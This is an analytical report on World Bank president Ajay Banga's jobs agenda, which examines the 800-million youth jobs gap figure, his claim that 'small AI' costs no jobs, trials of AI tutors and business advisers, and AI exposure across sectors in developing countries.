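# Ajay Banga on AI and jobs in developing countries

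## How jobs became the World Bank's goal, 2023 to 2025

Ajay Banga is president of the World Bank Group (the Bank), a development lender owned by 189 governments. He grew up in India, was chief executive of the payments company Mastercard, and took office in June 2023. The Bank lends to governments and gives grants to the poorest of them; its other arms finance private firms, insure investors against political risk and settle investment disputes. Banga has organized the Bank around a single aim, creating jobs in developing countries, arguing that far more young people there will soon need work than will find it. The spread of artificial intelligence complicates that argument, because the technology could help those workers or take work away from them.

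Banga complained that nobody asked what the World Bank's many activities achieved together. In a conversation at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in April 2026, he said he wanted to get staff away from building "a bridge here, a road there", according to a transcript the Bank published. He wanted such projects to add up to opportunities for young people. He had made the same case at the Bank's Annual Meetings in October 2025. In *Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga* (2025), he argued that a school that teaches a skill, a road that reaches a market and a clinic that keeps people fit all lead to jobs if they succeed. Two years of internal reform had cut the average project approval time from 19 months to 12 and replaced 153 internal metrics with 22 outcome indicators. He called these reforms the foundation and jobs the mission. The Bank still works on health, energy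 and schooling, but now with jobs as their common purpose.

The Bank made jobs its goal before it had a consistent way to measure its contribution to creating them. In that speech, Banga reported results including 20 million farmers with better access to technology and markets, 60 million people with new electricity connections and 300 million with health and nutrition services, but he gave no figure for jobs. According to the World Bank's *FAQ* (2026), the Bank launched a consistent indicator for its contribution to job creation only in April 2026. That same month, the Atlantic Council's president asked Banga how he would know in five years that the Bank had got this right, and Banga answered that he did not yet know the single metric.

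Banga defines a job broadly, to include a career in a large company, a post in a small one, running one's own business, and small-scale farming. In the World Bank transcript, he mentions that he grew up in India and describes a crisis among small farmers, whose children sell the family plot, have plenty of money for a short time, and end up in shantytowns looking for gig work. He says he has nothing against gig work but doubts that it is the best use of someone who had land. He would rather connect such families to cooperatives that get them better prices, fertilizer and water, so that farming becomes a business. A farmer who earns more from the same plot would then count as a success for the jobs agenda, even without any new hiring.

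The World Bank (2024) announced a Jobs Council in August 2024 to advise it on jobs, with members from government, business, civil society and academia. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the president of Singapore, and Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, lead it. In *Transcript of Panel Discussion on Jobs* (2025), from the Istana, the office of Singapore's president, Banga describes the council as a way to bring outside views into an organization whose parts had become isolated from one another.

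The strategy has three pillars. Governments build physical infrastructure, such as roads and power, and human infrastructure, such as schooling and healthcare. They also set predictable rules on land, taxes and business. Private capital then follows, with the Bank's investment and insurance arms carrying part of the risk. The strategy relies on private capital because, by Banga's figure, nearly 90 percent of jobs ultimately come from the private sector. He expects the jobs to appear mainly in five sectors, including infrastructure and tourism, though Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, reported in *Jobs for the next generation* (2026) that poor people work mostly outside those five.

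### The jobs gap

The urgency comes from a shortfall of about 800 million jobs. Some 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age, but those economies will produce only about 400 million jobs.

The figures and their wording have changed over time. In August 2024 the World Bank expected 420 million jobs over ten years, and Banga gave the same figures at the Annual Meetings that October, as Bloomberg reported in *World Bank Urges Action for Expected 800 Million Jobless Youth* (2024). A year later he spoke of roughly 400 million jobs and "10 to 15 years", and he repeated this in a February 2026 essay on the World Bank's blog. At the Atlantic Council the period was 15 years. The young people are also described differently, as entering the workforce, coming of working age or turning 18.

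Rounding 420 down to 400 is harmless, but stretching the period to 15 years is slightly misleading. *The Global Jobs Challenge* (Chrimes, Kose and colleagues, 2026), the Bank's main study of the subject, takes the 1.2 billion from United Nations population projections for 2025 to 2035. At that pace, 15 years would bring about 1.8 billion. Banga's illustration in October 2025, four young people entering the workforce every second for ten years, works out at about 1.26 billion, so the number evidently covers ten years. The count is 1.2 billion whether it covers people turning 15 or people turning 18. Reaching working age is different from entering the workforce, however, because someone may stay in school for years afterward. Tharman, sitting next to Banga in April 2025, put the number who would enter the workforce by 2035 at 800 million.

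The 400 million figure is harder to trace. Its closest match is a calculation by Chrimes and colleagues, who call it an "illustrative extrapolation" and warn that employment projections depend heavily on their assumptions. They calculate that if current trends continue, just over 400 million of the 1.2 billion would have work in 2035, and about 300 million would be neither working nor in education or training. On its page for the *Country Growth and Jobs Report*, a diagnostic tool it introduced in early 2025, the World Bank similarly says that only a fraction of the 1.2 billion will have work on the current path. Banga's figure is probably the same as the one from Chrimes and colleagues, but this is an inference, and the Bank was already using 420 million two years before their study came out. If the figures are the same, the 400 million is the number of people in one age group who will be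 working in 2035, whereas Banga usually presents it as the number of new jobs that economies will create.

Of the other 800 million, some 500 million would still be in education or training in 2035, many of them only just of working age, according to *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs*, a critique from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The World Bank acknowledged in its first announcement that some of the young people would be in further education, and pointed out that they would enter the labor market eventually. That is true, but they would not be jobless in 2035. The more worrying group is the remaining 300 million, who would be neither working nor studying or training. Chrimes and colleagues count about 240 million young people in the same position in 2025, so the increase over the decade would be about 60 million, which is serious but far smaller than 800 million.

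Retirements cut into the gap from the other side. Chrimes and colleagues compare three ways of counting the jobs that developing countries will need by 2035:

| Method | What it counts | Developing countries | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | Everyone who reaches working age | 1.2 billion | 332 million |
| Working-age | Those who reach working age minus those who leave it | 447 million | 234 million |
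| Ratio | The working-age figure, scaled by each country's average employment rate in 2010–19 | 269 million | 168 million |

The last method accounts for adults who don't seek jobs. If Banga's 400 million jobs were all additional, they would cover most of the need under the second method and more than cover it under the third. But this comparison combines all the countries, and a job in Vietnam doesn't help someone who needs work in Niger. The methods can give very different results in East Asia, where 280 million young people will reach working age by 2035 while the total working-age population shrinks by 25 million.

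Chrimes and colleagues nevertheless prefer the youth count. It needs few assumptions because the people in it are already alive, and a 65-year-old who leaves work does not automatically open a job for a 20-year-old with different skills. Both points are fair, but the table suggests that the evidence for the gap is much stronger for Africa than for the developing world as a whole. Few people in Sub-Saharan Africa will age out of work in the next decade, so the need for jobs there is large however it is counted.

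An older objection came from inside the Bank. In 2012, when the Bank's headline figure was 600 million new jobs over 15 years, its economist Martin Rama warned reporters that the number of jobs was not all that mattered. In many countries safety nets are too thin for people to stay out of work for long, he said in IPS's *For Development, Jobs May Outweigh Growth, World Bank Says* (2012), and most of the poor work long hours and earn too little. Chrimes and colleagues likewise write that when demand for labor falls in a poor economy, people tend to move from formal to informal work rather than into unemployment, and that employment statistics generally count subsistence farming and petty trade as jobs.

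Banga's definition of a job strengthens this objection. It includes the work of entrepreneurs and small farmers, so it presumably also includes that of a woman who sells vegetables at the roadside because no one will hire her. A shortage of jobs in this sense would show up less in the number of people without work than in what the work pays. The Bank seems to have accepted this point, at least in its measurements, since it says its April 2026 indicator is about better-paid jobs.

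Banga has mostly responded to a different doubt, that the forecast may be wrong. In May 2026 he argued that even if economists were 50 percent too low, and there would be 600 million jobs instead of 400 million, the gap would still be 600 million. Forecasters may be wrong, he argued, but not by 800 million. His arithmetic is correct, but numbers of this kind can be off by more than 50 percent. Chrimes and colleagues cite a study of India in which changing the assumed share of adults in the labor force changes the number of jobs needed by 2030 from 60 million to 148 million. They also caution against treating the number of jobs as fixed, since a larger population with more income buys more and so creates demand for labor. The larger problem is that Banga's test varies only the 400 million. Even if the jobs forecast is correct, the 800 million includes people such as a 17-year-old who is still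 at school in 2035.

The critic at the Center for Global Development accepts the scale of the problem, calling its order of magnitude staggering, but disputes the remedy. The critic suspects that many economists think Banga has chosen the wrong objective, because they believe countries should aim for growth and jobs will follow when growth goes well. The Bank's study accommodates both views by framing the goal as jobs but recommending policies for growth. But an appendix to the study estimates that in developing countries, one extra percentage point of economic growth is associated with only about 0.2 points of extra employment growth, half the rate in rich countries. Over three years, the figure rises to 0.6 in rich countries but barely changes in developing ones. The critic argues that in an economy with plenty of workers and little capital, training people and cutting red tape will not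 be enough, and that governments should subsidize jobs directly, through an auction that awards the subsidy to the firms that promise the most verified jobs for the least money.

The 0.2 estimate probably understates the benefit of growth. Chrimes and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for wage employment and self-employment, which they used as proxies for formal and informal work. Wage employment rises with growth, while self-employment tends to fall. Much of the effect of growth in a poor country is to move people from self-employment into wage work, which a count of everyone at work largely misses. This is more encouraging for Banga's agenda than the headline estimate, although it is again a reason to track the quality of work.

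### AI and the projection

None of these figures includes an estimate of AI's effect. Banga acknowledged this at the Atlantic Council while comparing 1.2 billion people with 400 million jobs. According to the World Bank transcript, he added, "and yes, that's pre-AI", and then said he thinks AI is different in the developing world than in the developed world. The conversation moved on before he could explain how.

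The gap of 800 million does not account for work that AI may take over or help to create. The gap will be wider than Banga says if AI displaces workers on a large scale, and narrower if AI makes small firms productive enough to hire. The figure is therefore not evidence for either forecast. It can only show that many developing countries would be short of good jobs even if AI had no effect on employment.

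Chrimes and colleagues treat AI as a separate source of uncertainty. They think its immediate effects may be milder in developing countries than in rich ones, but that developing countries are worse placed to gain from it. As of 2022 only a quarter of people in low-income countries were online, and in mid-2025 those countries accounted for less than 1 percent of ChatGPT use. They also caution that, according to early evidence, employers may slow hiring for some entry-level positions where AI can do a large share of the tasks. This matters for the jobs gap because the generation aged 15 to 24 will be looking for entry-level work.

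At the Spring Meetings panel of April 2025, a year before the "pre-AI" remark, Naranzaya Batsaikhan, a 22-year-old from Ulaanbaatar, asked by video whether AI would lead to a world without work or help people become more productive. She addressed the question to Tharman. Banga was also on stage, but he does not respond to it in the Istana transcript. Tharman said that nobody knows in advance whether AI's larger effect will be to displace workers or to help them do more while keeping their jobs. He said it depends on education and training from the earliest years onward, and on what people use AI for. He thought developing countries should focus mainly on "small AI", practical uses that raise productivity in every sector, rather than on who builds the leading language model. His examples came from farming: soil health, the right amount of water, and the right fertilizer at the right time.

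Tharman tied this to what Banga had just said on the same stage about smallholders, who would do better with improved seeds, weather prediction and access to markets. Tharman saw more productive farms as the way to get people out of low-value agriculture and into better-paid work in other sectors, while Banga wanted farming to pay well enough that the next generation would not sell the land. Tharman's approach depends on other sectors hiring the people who are no longer needed on farms once technology raises output. By October 2025 Banga was using the term "small AI" himself, for one of the tools available to farmers in cooperatives.

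## Small AI and the claim that it costs no jobs, October 2025 to January 2026

Banga was contrasting small AI with big AI by the Bank's Annual Meetings in October 2025, and possibly earlier. He told a town hall with civil society groups that most emerging markets lacked the computing power and electricity for big AI, and that he preferred AI "application-oriented rather than big-language oriented" (Wasif 2025, *World Bank/IMF Annual Meetings*). He mentioned small AI only in passing in his plenary speech later that week. Three months later, it was a main theme of his interviews at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

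Banga borrowed the term "small AI". In October 2026 he said it came from a meeting of the Jobs Council, according to the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026). Tharman, who co-chairs the council, had used the term on stage with Banga in April 2025, which fits that account.

In *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), a brief from April, the Bank loosely defines small AI as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve a specific local problem where infrastructure and skills are scarce. Two of its digital managers, Sangbu Kim and Christine Zhenwei Qiang, add in a blog post of the same name that such tools can work with small datasets and are best suited to narrow problems, such as one crop disease. Their examples include Nuru, a Kenyan app that diagnoses a diseased leaf from a photograph without a continuous internet connection. They concede that small AI "may have limits in scale".

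Banga argues that very few developing countries have everything big AI requires. To make large language models work well, a country needs a great deal of computing power, electricity and data, and people who know how to use them. He concludes that developing countries instead need applications that are each built for a particular task and are light enough for existing phones and clinics. He made this argument most fully in Singapore in May 2026, in a conversation that the Bank published as *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*.

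A country doesn't have to run a large model to use one. A shopkeeper in Nairobi can put questions to a model in an American data center through WhatsApp. Banga argues that this assumes data will always flow freely across borders, so that companies based in five countries can serve all the others, and he expects governments to start treating data as a matter of national security. He may be right, but his argument depends heavily on this political forecast. As long as data does cross borders, whoever runs the model has to supply the computing power and most of the electricity. The two most detailed trials of AI tools discussed below both relied on a large American model.

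### The leaf and the rash

Banga nearly always illustrates small AI with the same two stories. One is about a woman in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, who farms a small plot, belongs to a cooperative and can't read. She points an old phone at the back of a diseased leaf, and an application on a platform that Google built identifies the disease and the insecticide that treats it. She doesn't need to know or pronounce either name. She presses a button and the cooperative delivers the insecticide. When he told the story at Columbia University in October 2026, he added that she can speak to the tool and that the treatment costs 25 rupees, as IANS reported in *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief* (2026).

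The other story takes place in a rural clinic in Indonesia, staffed by a nurse, a diagnostic practitioner and a midwife. A patient comes in with a rash that the nurse doesn't recognize. She photographs it and sends the picture to a doctor her clinic shares with ten other clinics. The doctor feeds the picture into a simple AI application that runs on local computing power. If the answer is eczema, the patient might go home with an ointment. If the rash looks worrying, the patient might be told to go to a regional hospital within 14 days.

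In both stories the software solves only part of the problem. A diagnosis is of little use to a farmer who can't buy the treatment, or to a patient with no hospital to go to. Pethe's essay *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (2026), subtitled "Knowing the problem doesn't pay for the solution," describes a Kenyan farmer whose app has just confirmed a pest in her maize. Banga's farmer is better off because her cooperative stocks a cheap insecticide and brings it to her. Banga seems well aware of this. NDTV reported that after his visit to Uttar Pradesh he described digital tools as the glue that held the cooperatives and the rest of the system together, and said, "Proof of concept is it works, and now we need to scale it."

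The rash story has changed in a way that matters for jobs. In Wasif's account of the 2025 town hall, the nurse diagnoses the rash with an app. In the Singapore version, she sends the case to a doctor, who uses the app. If the nurse relies on the app alone, it does work that would otherwise need a doctor, and so displaces doctors wherever they were doing that work. An app that lets the doctor look after more clinics augments at least that doctor's work.

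### "No negative job consequences"

Banga made his strongest claim about jobs at Davos in January 2026, in an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV. He said that big AI might slow white-collar hiring in the West but had not yet caused mass layoffs. He called small AI "a productivity enhancer with no negative job consequences, only positive". He also warned that if the conversation stayed on large Western systems, "we will lose the hearts and minds of emerging markets". Elsewhere at Davos he said that AI could help farmers, health workers and education workers do a better job, according to Business Today's *Job crisis to get worse?* (2026). In May he made a milder claim, telling an audience in Singapore that his small AI cases were "not anti-job examples".

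Banga's distinction between slower hiring and layoffs is less reassuring for the young people he worries about most, because slower hiring makes it harder to find a first job. The phrase "productivity enhancer" raises a larger problem. A tool that raises productivity lets fewer people do the same work, so its effect on jobs depends on how much more work gets done.

Suppose a farm service has 100 advisers for 50,000 farmers, or 500 per adviser, and a new tool lets each adviser handle 1,000.

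| Farmers served | Advisers needed without the tool | Advisers needed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 150,000 | 300 | 150 |

If the service keeps serving the same number of farmers, it needs only half the advisers. If it reaches twice as many, all of them keep their jobs, and if it reaches three times as many, it has to hire 50 more. Employment falls unless the service grows at least as fast as each adviser's output.

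The outcome then depends largely on who pays. With a fixed wage budget, the service would keep its 100 advisers and reach 50,000 more farmers, which would help those farmers but create no advisory jobs. A finance ministry short of money might prefer to keep only 50 advisers and save the other 50 salaries. The service would grow to 150 advisers only if the government spent more or farmers started paying for advice now that it takes half the labor to provide.

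Some companies already market tools of this kind as a way to save labor. AgFunderNews's *AI in India* describes software from a firm called Myca that plans the work of advisers agribusinesses send to farmers. Myca says the software raises the number of farmers per adviser from 10 to 60 and is meant to help clients grow without hiring in proportion. At that rate, a client would need to reach six times as many farmers to keep all its advisers busy.

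The best argument for Banga's claim is that the service barely exists in most of the places he has in mind. Most countries have only one public adviser for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. An app can't replace an adviser the woman in Uttar Pradesh probably never had, or a doctor in a village without one. Advisory services also seem to have plenty of room to expand. In the Indian state of Odisha, a public advisory program that now uses AI grew from about three million farmers in 2022 to more than seven million, as IANS reported in *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026). With growth on that scale, the number of farmers served could rise faster than output per adviser, even if that output doubled, though software that answers farmers directly may need few advisers. A farmer who saves her crop also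 has more to sell, which creates work for people who transport, store and process it.

The best argument against Banga's claim concerns farmers and the laborers they hire. Farming once employed most people in the countries that are now rich, and today it employs a few percent. As incomes rise, people spend a smaller share of them on food, so when each farmer grows more, a country eventually needs fewer farmers. One woman who saves her crop is better off, but if millions do so, prices may fall, and the farmers who gained least from the tool may give up their land. Exports can delay the loss of farm jobs but probably can't prevent it everywhere.

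Historically, the movement of workers off farms has been mostly good, because those who left found better-paid work. Tharman wants this to happen again. But Banga can't easily hold both that other sectors will create too few jobs and that higher farm productivity carries no risk to employment. He can reconcile the two if farming pays well enough that people stay, which might work for a generation where yields are very low.

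The Bank's project in Uttar Pradesh shows how a new method can create some jobs while reducing the need for others, although the method here is not AI. In June 2026 the World Bank (2026) reported that farmers there were trying direct seeding, planting rice straight into the field instead of first growing seedlings in nurseries. The Bank expects this to create jobs for machinery operators, warehouse managers and distributors, and also lists lower costs as a benefit. Some of the savings presumably come from using less labor. The new jobs may well be better than the old ones, but the people who used to tend and transplant the seedlings won't necessarily get them.

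Taken literally, Banga's claim is too strong. For the near future, it is plausible for advisers and health workers in places that have far too few of them. But it doesn't follow for everyone who lives off farming, and it doesn't cover workers in developing countries whose jobs are exposed to big AI.

### What trials of AI tools have measured

A good trial could in principle settle some of this. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most careful, which the Bank's own researchers ran in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State, to test an AI tutor for English. They invited first-year senior secondary students, typically 15 years old, at nine public schools. About half were interested, and a lottery assigned 657 of them to the program and 671 to a comparison group. The program offered twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks in June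 and July 2024. Students sat in pairs at a computer and worked with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, while a teacher kept them on task.

Students who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, which covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. That gain is roughly enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. The gain was 0.24 in English alone, and 0.21 on the school's regular exam, which covered far more than the program did. The median effect in education trials in low- and middle-income countries is about 0.10. De Simone and colleagues put the cost at about $48 per student and equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The schooling figure is that high partly because students learn so little in an ordinary year.

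Only 64 percent of the students with places and 50 percent of the comparison group took the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this, but it fell by half, to 0.16, when they left out the largest school. The comparison group also got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the added hours and supervision. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the teachers' time explains much, since tutoring in large groups usually achieves little.

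The trial did not measure employment, which would have been hard to do with 15-year-olds. De Simone and colleagues estimate that better English would raise the students' later wages by 14 percent, but they calculated this from the returns to learning in Kenya, not from the students' actual wages. The result does support Banga's claim for teachers. The program needed them in the classroom, and the researchers expect a growing shortage of secondary teachers in Sub-Saharan Africa, so a tool that lets each teacher do more is unlikely to put many out of work soon.

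A trial with small businesses in Kenya was more relevant to the labor market, and its results were less encouraging. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports on an experiment with 640 business owners that ran from May to November 2023. The researchers gave 322 of them access to an adviser on WhatsApp, which also ran on GPT-4, and gave the other 318 a business training guide. The owners reported their sales and profits in three surveys before the adviser became available and four afterward.

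On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But according to the later journal version, owners who had been doing worse than the median before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those above the median may have done over 15 percent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. According to the appendix from Otis and colleagues, if the adviser had no effect, chance alone would produce a gain that large about 7 percent of the time and a loss that large less than 1 percent of the time.

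Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' summary for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that weaker owners tended to follow the generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which reduced their margins. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. A cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

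The researchers mainly measured sales and profits, not how many people the businesses employed. The trial is still awkward for Banga, because he counts running one's own business as a job, and a tenth less revenue is a negative consequence for someone in that job. His defenders could say that an open-ended business adviser is not small AI. A leaf app gives one answer to one question, which leaves much less room for a bad choice. That defense is fair and a good argument for narrow tools, but it means he can't also count the gains from chatbots such as the one in Edo as evidence for small AI.

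The Kenyan owners also differed from Banga's farmer. They were 26 on average, and more than half had finished college. If AI advice helps people with good judgment most, it could widen the gap between them and illiterate smallholders. Ramesh Chand, a former member of the Indian government's policy think tank, said at a panel described in IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) that AI must narrow the divide between technologically advanced farmers and ordinary smallholders.

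There is much less evidence for tuberculosis screening, another of the Bank's favorite examples. Kim and Qiang write that mobile AI tools in India screen for the disease on handheld devices without a broadband connection, and the Bank's April brief makes a similar point. Neither gives the number of patients, the error rate or a comparison with ordinary screening, and neither mentions employment. Better screening should find more people who need treatment and so create more work for clinics, but whether clinics hire more staff depends on health budgets.

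There are some figures on the effects of AI-based farm forecasts, but none on jobs. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials gave small farmers in two districts AI-based forecasts of the monsoon several weeks before it was due. Some farmers had net savings of up to $560 each, according to EPIC India, citing the Bank's 2026 World Development Report. Forecasts could increase or reduce hiring, since a farmer who expects good rain may plant more and take on workers, while one who expects a poor season may save money by not hiring.

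The Bank explicitly links small AI to employment in *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), a feature from August. Its highlights include the claim that digital farming tools, with the Bank's support, are helping to "create new job opportunities", but they give no number. The piece is promotional and not an evaluation, so it shows what the Bank hopes for more than what has happened.

Unsurprisingly, the trials leave employment out. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how randomized trials of generative AI mostly compare the performance of people with and without a tool. Job losses may fall on someone outside the trial, such as an adviser whom people no longer call, or a cafe owner whose customers now rent gaming accessories next door. To detect these losses, researchers would have to introduce a tool in some districts but not others, then measure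 everyone's work, including that of people who never used it.

A trial under way in Kenya is a small step in this direction. It assigns an AI farm advice tool by "agripreneur", a local entrepreneur who works with farmers, so an agripreneur and the farmers they serve either all get the tool or all go without it. According to J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*, the pilot runs until January 2027, and a full trial will follow.

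## Job sectors, skills and private employers, spring and summer 2026

Better tools for farmers and nurses won't by themselves employ hundreds of millions of young people. In three long public conversations in 2026, Banga named the same five sectors where he expects the work to come from: infrastructure, small-farm agriculture, primary healthcare, tourism and value-added manufacturing. He spoke at the Atlantic Council in April, at the ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore, on May 21, and at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, on June 18. In April he said most countries need infrastructure, but the rest of the list depends on the country.

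Infrastructure provides construction jobs first, then the work that the finished road or power line makes possible. According to the World Bank transcript of the April conversation, Banga wants electricity connections that can run a hair salon or a chicken hatchery, not just a light and a fan. He expects the farming cooperatives he favors to create work on farms and in the businesses that sell to farms or buy from them. New clinics would hire nurses, midwives and diagnostic staff.

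Banga says tourism creates more jobs per dollar invested than any other industry, and that these jobs range from waitress to general manager. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stephen C. Freidheim Symposium on Global Economics*, he compared India's 14 million tourists a year with New York City's more than 60 million, though the New York figure presumably includes domestic tourists.

Banga's definition of value-added manufacturing includes refining minerals in the countries that mine them, making furniture and food, and creative work such as fashion and art. He described two young women in Kenya who started out drying blemished mangoes that nobody would buy, and whose company now has revenue of $24 million. It employs 60 people, or one for every $400,000 of revenue. The company shows that a business can grow large without hiring many people, though it may support many more jobs among mango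 growers.

For three of the sectors, Banga cites targets for 2030:

| Sector | Target for 2030 | Progress by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Electricity for 300 million people in Africa | 55 million |
| Small-farm agriculture | $9 billion of funding a year; 100 million farmers reached | 11 million farmers |
| Primary healthcare | 1.5 billion people reached | 575 million |
| Tourism | None cited | |
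| Value-added manufacturing | None cited | |

None of these targets is measured in jobs. Healthcare is ahead of Banga's April forecast of a little over 400 million by June. The electricity target is harder to meet, because the Bank and its partner, the African Development Bank, would have to connect about 54 million people a year until the end of 2030, roughly as many as they have connected in total so far. Banga said that the pace had doubled since they set the goal, but that he had no idea whether they would reach it. The 11 million farmers are fewer than the 20 million he reported in October 2025, so the two figures presumably measure different things.

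Gill, the Bank's chief economist, was less positive about the five sectors when he opened its 2026 conference on development economics. According to the transcript, the World Bank's *Daron Acemoglu on the Good-Jobs Imperative* (2026), he said that they already employ about 43 percent of workers, but that tourism and manufacturing had not done particularly well at adding jobs over the past 20 years. He counted agribusiness among the five but not ordinary farming, where he said employment should shrink. He hopes that many smallholders' children will leave the land for something better, whereas Banga wants them to have a reason to stay.

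### Why these five

In April and May, Banga defended the list by saying that the five sectors don't rely on rich countries moving jobs to poor ones. In June he put a new reason first, that in all five "the effect of AI is further away". He made clear that he meant large language models and the displacement of workers such as customer service staff.

Banga's argument about outsourcing is mostly political. He said that over 30 years companies moved manufacturing to countries with cheaper labor, and that rich countries did too little for the people who lost their jobs, which led to instability. That history is a reason to expect rich countries to resist more outsourcing, but it doesn't show that outsourcing was bad for the countries that gained the work. Banga said in June, though, that technology had displaced more jobs than trade. Refining minerals locally would also take work from other countries,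 but mainly from China, which by his figure controls 90 percent of the trade in processed minerals.

The claim about AI is easier to test. The Bank's researchers measure a job's exposure by how much the skills it needs overlap with what generative AI can do, and its complementarity by how likely people are to remain essential to it. Exposed jobs are at risk of displacement if their complementarity is low, and more likely to be augmented if it is high.

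Banga's claim holds up best for construction and farming. Manual jobs have low exposure to AI. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2026), by Franziska Ohnsorge, the Bank's chief economist for South Asia, includes a chart covering 31 developing countries. In it, agriculture and construction appear to be among the sectors with the smallest share of earnings exposed. But Banga also wants farmers to use AI now, so the only thing he can call distant for them is displacement by big AI.

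Healthcare is different because doctors have high exposure to AI but also high complementarity with it, so AI will probably help most of them do their work. It is even less likely to displace doctors in the rural clinics Banga describes, because doctors are scarce there.

In tourism, booking agents are probably exposed to AI, because answering questions, comparing prices and taking reservations are much like call-center work. But they may be a small part of the industry, and AI can't clean a hotel room or cook dinner. AI could even help tourism by improving trip planning. Banga complained that visitors to Egypt see the museum and go home without hearing of the White Desert, and a travel chatbot could tell them about it.

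Manufacturing is the weakest case. Factory laborers have low exposure on the Bank's measure, but it covers generative AI and not robots. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, said in his keynote at the Bank's conference that Mexican manufacturing suffered badly when American companies started using robots. Work they had sent to Mexico moved back to the United States, and small makers of auto parts lost jobs. A country can therefore lose factory work to automation without installing any robots. A bakery or furniture workshop that sells to its neighbors is safer than an exporter. Creative work, which Banga places in this sector, fits his claim poorly because generative AI already produces images, music and text.

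### The office work the list leaves out

Banga's list leaves out call centers, back offices and software services, which employ many educated young people in India and the Philippines. These jobs meet neither of his criteria because they depend on outsourcing and are directly exposed to big AI.

The World Bank (2025) published a study of AI and employment in its *South Asia Development Update* in October 2025. According to the Bank's summary, *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, only 22 percent of jobs in the region were exposed to AI, but they accounted for 42 percent of all wages. About 15 percent of all jobs were exposed but complementary, and 7 percent were exposed with low complementarity. These shares depend on the study's cutoff, which classed a job as exposed if it scored above the median of 583 occupations. This shows which jobs are more exposed than others, but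 not how many jobs AI could do.

The study also examined how online job listings changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Listings in the most exposed occupations fell by around 20 percent relative to other fields, the South Asian Herald reported. Listings for call-center agents fell 24 percent relative to those for machine operators. Listings for software developers, accountants and proofreaders also contributed to the decline, but those for lawyers and teachers, who are exposed but hard to replace, followed much the same trend as listings for less exposed jobs.

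Demand for AI skills grew at the same time, with the share of listings related to AI rising from 2.9 percent in January 2023 to 6.5 percent in March 2025. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) reports a 30 percent wage premium for these skills. This demand benefits software engineers who can retrain, but probably not most call-center agents.

Employers can post fewer vacancies while keeping their existing staff, so a drop in listings doesn't necessarily mean a drop in employment. The 24 percent fall is also relative to machine operators, so it could partly reflect more hiring of them. Technology companies in many countries also cut back after the pandemic boom for reasons that had little to do with AI. But lawyers and teachers were spared, which one would expect if AI were at least part of the cause.

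In slides presented in Tokyo in February 2026, Ohnsorge reported that firms handling outsourced business services adopted AI rapidly and slowed their hiring, while India's exports of computer services surged. She concluded that the losses fell on younger workers with upper-middle levels of skill. India's outsourcing firms had the kind of growth that could save jobs in the farm adviser example, but it apparently wasn't enough to keep up hiring.

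Ohnsorge's data don't cover the Philippines, whose economy relies heavily on similar work. There is little reason to think Philippine call centers would be immune, but the Indian figures can't show how far hiring there has fallen.

Banga reasonably leaves this industry off his list of places to look for new jobs. Only 7 percent of South Asian jobs are in the riskiest group, and a government that built its employment plan around call centers now would be taking a large gamble. But office work has been one of the main ways for educated people in poorer countries to earn a good wage without emigrating, and the five sectors offer few obvious substitutes for a graduate who would have become a junior programmer. The list also doesn't help people who already have these jobs.

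### Schools, power and phone taxes

Banga thinks many governments focus on universities too early. He said in Singapore that leaders in developing countries talk to him eagerly about the next university they want to build, when they should first make sure that primary and secondary schools are good. Young people can then go on to further education or learn a trade, depending on what they want to do. He wants the Bank to agree with each country on the training that its future jobs will need, including digital skills.

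Acemoglu's history of American employment supports this order. In the first half of the 20th century, he said, new factories needed new skills, and the country had just greatly expanded its high schools. Employers also provided some of the training. But his account also shows why schooling isn't enough, because graduates needed factories to hire them. If a country improves its schools but its firms don't grow, better-educated people will be looking for the same few jobs.

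AI makes it harder to choose which skills to teach. Ohnsorge finds the greatest risk among upper-middle-skilled workers rather than the least educated. Secondary schools that prepare students for routine office work could be training them for jobs that are disappearing. Banga's idea of matching skills to each country's sectors is a sensible response if governments can predict which sectors will hire.

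By Banga's count, the 1.2 billion young people will turn 18 over the next 15 years, so the youngest are now about three. Better primary schools would help the youngest children but would come too late for today's teenagers, who need secondary schooling and vocational training soon.

Digital skills are of little use to people who can't afford to go online. Banga complained in Singapore that most governments in emerging markets tax handsets and data plans to raise revenue, which he called the opposite of what they should do if they want digital growth. He also mentioned rules that make it hard to lay cables, missing undersea and cross-border links, and the lack of digital identity systems. The World Bank aims to reach a billion people with digital access and services by 2030, including 600 million using broadband, according to its *Digital and AI* (2026).

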